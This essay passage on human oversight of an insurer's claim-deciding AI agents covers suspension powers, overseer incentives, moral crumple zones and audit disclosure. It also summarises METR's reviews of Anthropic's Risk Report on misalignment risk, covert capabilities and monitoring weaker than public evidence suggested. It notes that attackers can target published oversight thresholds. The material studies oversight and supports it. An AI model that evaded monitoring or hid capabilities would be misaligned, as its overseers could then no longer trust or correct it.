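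Reviewers see many errors first but have the least power to prevent them. A reviewer who reports a pattern and hears nothing will probably stop reporting, so the head of claims quality should tell her what happened to each report. In the air traffic case, controllers and their supervisors can override the software's advice immediately and disable a malfunctioning system. The insurer could give its reviewers a smaller version of that power by letting any two of them hold all automated refusals of one type of claim for a day. A false alarm would delay some decisions, but examiners could clear them the next morning.

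For longer restrictions, the insurer needs a named person to decide, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The director should be able to act without the sales department's agreement and before anyone has proved the cause of a fault. Resuming should be harder than suspending, so she could suspend a type of claim on her own but lift the suspension only after the examiners have tested the repair.

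Her incentives matter as much as her formal authority. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI outputs quickly. At the insurer, every valid claim the agents refuse also makes the quarter's results look better. A director whose bonus depends on low payouts or on the share of claims decided automatically would lose money by doing her job. Her pay should depend on neither, and the head of claims quality should report to the board's risk committee, not to sales or the director.

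A company can also change the rule that requires it to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. Nathan Calvin, a critic, objected that the new version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the original limit was a guess, but a limit protects nobody if the people it constrains can remove it when it would restrict them. The insurer could allow only its board to change the 3% limit, require the board to publish its reasons, and bar any change while a group's error rate is above the limit.

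### Institutions that expect overseers to err

Even carefully appointed overseers can fail, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows from democratic theory the idea that a government is worth trusting partly because it is designed on the assumption that officials may fail, with elections, courts and the separation of powers to check them.

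Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision as it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review and correct it later. The insurer's reviewers are first-degree overseers when they approve refusals, while its examiners are second-degree. Laux proposes six principles for designing their roles:

- *Justification.* An organisation should give reasons for using the system and evidence that the planned oversight works. The insurer could plant errors before launch and publish how many its reviewers caught.
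- *Periodical mandates.* Auditors should rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win the next contract.
- *Collective decisions.* A group is harder to corrupt than one person, and its members can correct one another's mistakes.
- *Limited competence of institutions.* "Competence" here means remit. No overseer should have all the power, and second-degree overseers should be able to check one another.
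- *Justiciability and accountability.* People need a way to appeal and, where an overseer was negligent, perhaps to claim damages.
- *Transparency.* The public should know whether human involvement is real, how well it performs and whether overseers themselves rely on AI.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes away knowledge of where the insurer's files go wrong, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. The draft AI Act required two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match. Laux argues that two people may guard against bad motives but are almost always too few to improve judgement, which would require at least three. The insurer's examiners already use a third person to settle disagreements. But a committee would delay an urgent suspension,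 which is a good reason to let one person stop the system and require several to restart it.

Laux wrote mainly for public bodies, and his argument is theoretical. He expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. For example, at the insurer, an honest, rotating panel of three would still approve the decision to refuse the photographer if all three saw only her average income.

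### Judging the arrangement

Manheim and Homewood provide a form with seven fields for documenting each method of oversight or control. The insurer might complete the form for the director's power to suspend as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Suspension of automated decisions on one type of claim |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control |
| Risks addressed | H-3, deciding claims after a group's error rate has passed the limit |
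| Human involvement | The head of claims quality raises the alert; the director or her deputy decides |
| Conditions for it to work | Examiners use original documents; enough staff can decide claims by hand |
| Ways it can fail | The sample misses the fault; the director hesitates; queued decisions still go out |
| Review plan | A drill every quarter and a review after each real suspension |

The fifth field is the easiest to neglect. If the insurer dismisses its examiners to save money, the director keeps her formal power but has nobody to decide the suspended claims.

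Manheim and Homewood also suggest a simple measure for when nothing better exists, coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose reviewers read 4% of claims at random, recognise half the wrong decisions and correct 90% of those in time to help the claimant. They repair 1.8% of errors (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.9). If they instead check every lost-earnings refusal against bank statements and recognise 80% of the wrong ones, they repair 72% (1 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 36 of the 50 extra errors each week. Correcting the file would not improve the insurer's result on this measure, however, because it reduces the number of errors rather than increasing the share repaired.

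For the organisation as a whole, they adapt a maturity model from Microsoft with five levels:

1. The team has not defined its risks or measured its controls, and publishes nothing about them. Outsiders should treat any controls as false reassurance.
2. The team publicises safeguards that leave out key risks.
3. The team correctly maps its risks and safeguards in public, but doesn't monitor all the important ones.
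4. The team also analyses trade-offs and publishes its safeguards with the system, but covers only part of the system's life or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. The team covers every appropriate risk, including those disclosed for similar systems, documents its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new uses and risks.

An insurer that advertises "a human in every loop" while its reviewers see only average incomes would be at level 2. The model is more useful as a list of what to ask for than as a grade. It gives great weight to publication, so a company with excellent private controls could score poorly, and Manheim and Homewood present no data on whether higher levels lead to less harm.

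A drill provides more direct evidence. Rehearsing the technical shutdown shows whether the agents stop, but the insurer also needs to know whether anyone will give the order. Once a quarter, the head of claims quality could send the director a realistic alert without warning, sometimes while she is on leave. Whoever receives it would suspend one type of claim for an hour, and an observer would record every call that person made before doing so. If the deputy calls the head of sales for permission, the deputy does not in practice have the authority shown on the chart.

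The insurer should time two intervals, from alert to restriction and from alert to redesign. Suppose a new fault causes 50 wrong refusals a week in a type of claim that isn't held for approval. If the director takes ten days to suspend automated decisions on those claims, about 71 people receive a wrong refusal after the alert; if she takes one day, about seven do. The redesign may take another six weeks, during which examiners decide the claims by hand. An insurer that recorded only the first interval could count its response as a success even if the suspension lasted a year.

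### Cost, and who bears it

Oversight on this scale is expensive. Suppose the insurer needs four more examiners at a total of €300,000 a year. If it wrongly refuses 50 claims a week, each worth €9,000, claimants lose about €23.4 million a year, far more than the examiners cost. But the insurer would have to pay both the examiners and the claims they find, so a manager who counts only the company's money would conclude that oversight loses about €23.7 million a year. Any cost comparison has to include the people outside the company, and the insurer cannot be the only one to make it.

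Some systems need little oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a text adventure game built on a model that has its own safeguards. They ask developers to state such a judgement openly, with the costs and benefits, because it is easy to call a product harmless without thinking about it. An agent that sorts the insurer's incoming post might qualify if a misdirected letter still reaches the right desk a day later. A small insurer could also save money by having one person be both head of claims quality and compliance officer, provided that person has no sales target.

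### When the overseer takes the blame

Naming overseers makes it easier to blame them. M. C. Elish, whose 2019 paper Gaube and colleagues cite, described people in this position as *moral crumple zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

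The insurer's reviewers would fit this description if they approved refusals based on the finished file. The photographer would complain, and the insurer would find a reviewer's name on the refusal, reprimand that reviewer and close the matter. The engineers who designed the income box and the managers who approved it would not appear in the record.

Removing names would be a poor solution, because some overseers neglect their work. Laux notes that doctors already face liability for negligence and considers extending it to other overseers. Such liability is fair only if the overseer had the evidence, time and authority to act. Planted errors can help show whether she did. If the insurer's reviewers as a group catch only 24% of a certain kind of error, a reviewer who misses one has done no worse than most of her colleagues would have, and the insurer should investigate the screen and the workload.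 If they catch 95% and she repeatedly misses that kind of error, the problem is more likely to be hers.

The director should have the same protection. When the director asks for more examiners and the board refuses, the insurer should record the request and who refused it, so that responsibility stays with the people who had the power to decide.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Insiders also judge their own arrangement leniently, which is a reason to bring in outsiders, but much depends on what those outsiders can see, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to argue that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophe in high-stakes settings. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how likely misalignment is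 and whether safeguards would limit the harm. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

The evaluation group METR published its assessment of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and its feedback did not change METR's conclusions.

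The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

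The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than the argument for it. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, that finding becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, as it did in Google DeepMind's safety case. The insurer would be in a similar position if an auditor found that its agents had leaked no medical records only because they didn't yet have access to email.

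Outside review can also change a company's documents. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

### What to publish and what to show auditors

Publishing everything would also create risks. Gaube and colleagues note that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves. If the insurer announced that payments below €20,000 need no approval, it could expect many fraudulent claims just under that amount.

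One proposal is to publish a summary and give auditors the full data. The insurer could safely publish its error rate for each income group, say who can suspend the agents, and report how long the last suspension took. Auditors would also see the payment limits, the sampling schedule and the refused claims. This fits Manheim and Homewood's requirement that documentation be either public or externally reviewed. It would also fill many of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found, since naming the person who can suspend a system gives an attacker little help.

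Anthropic has since moved towards fuller access for auditors. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an arrangement announced on 15 October gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

The extra access seems to have mattered. METR used extensive non-public data in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

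Readers still have to take much of this on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a different reason from keeping attackers out. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

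The insurer's auditors should have the same rights. If they cannot publish the error rates when they conclude that the agents handle freelancers' claims safely, they should at least be able to say that the insurer withheld the rates.
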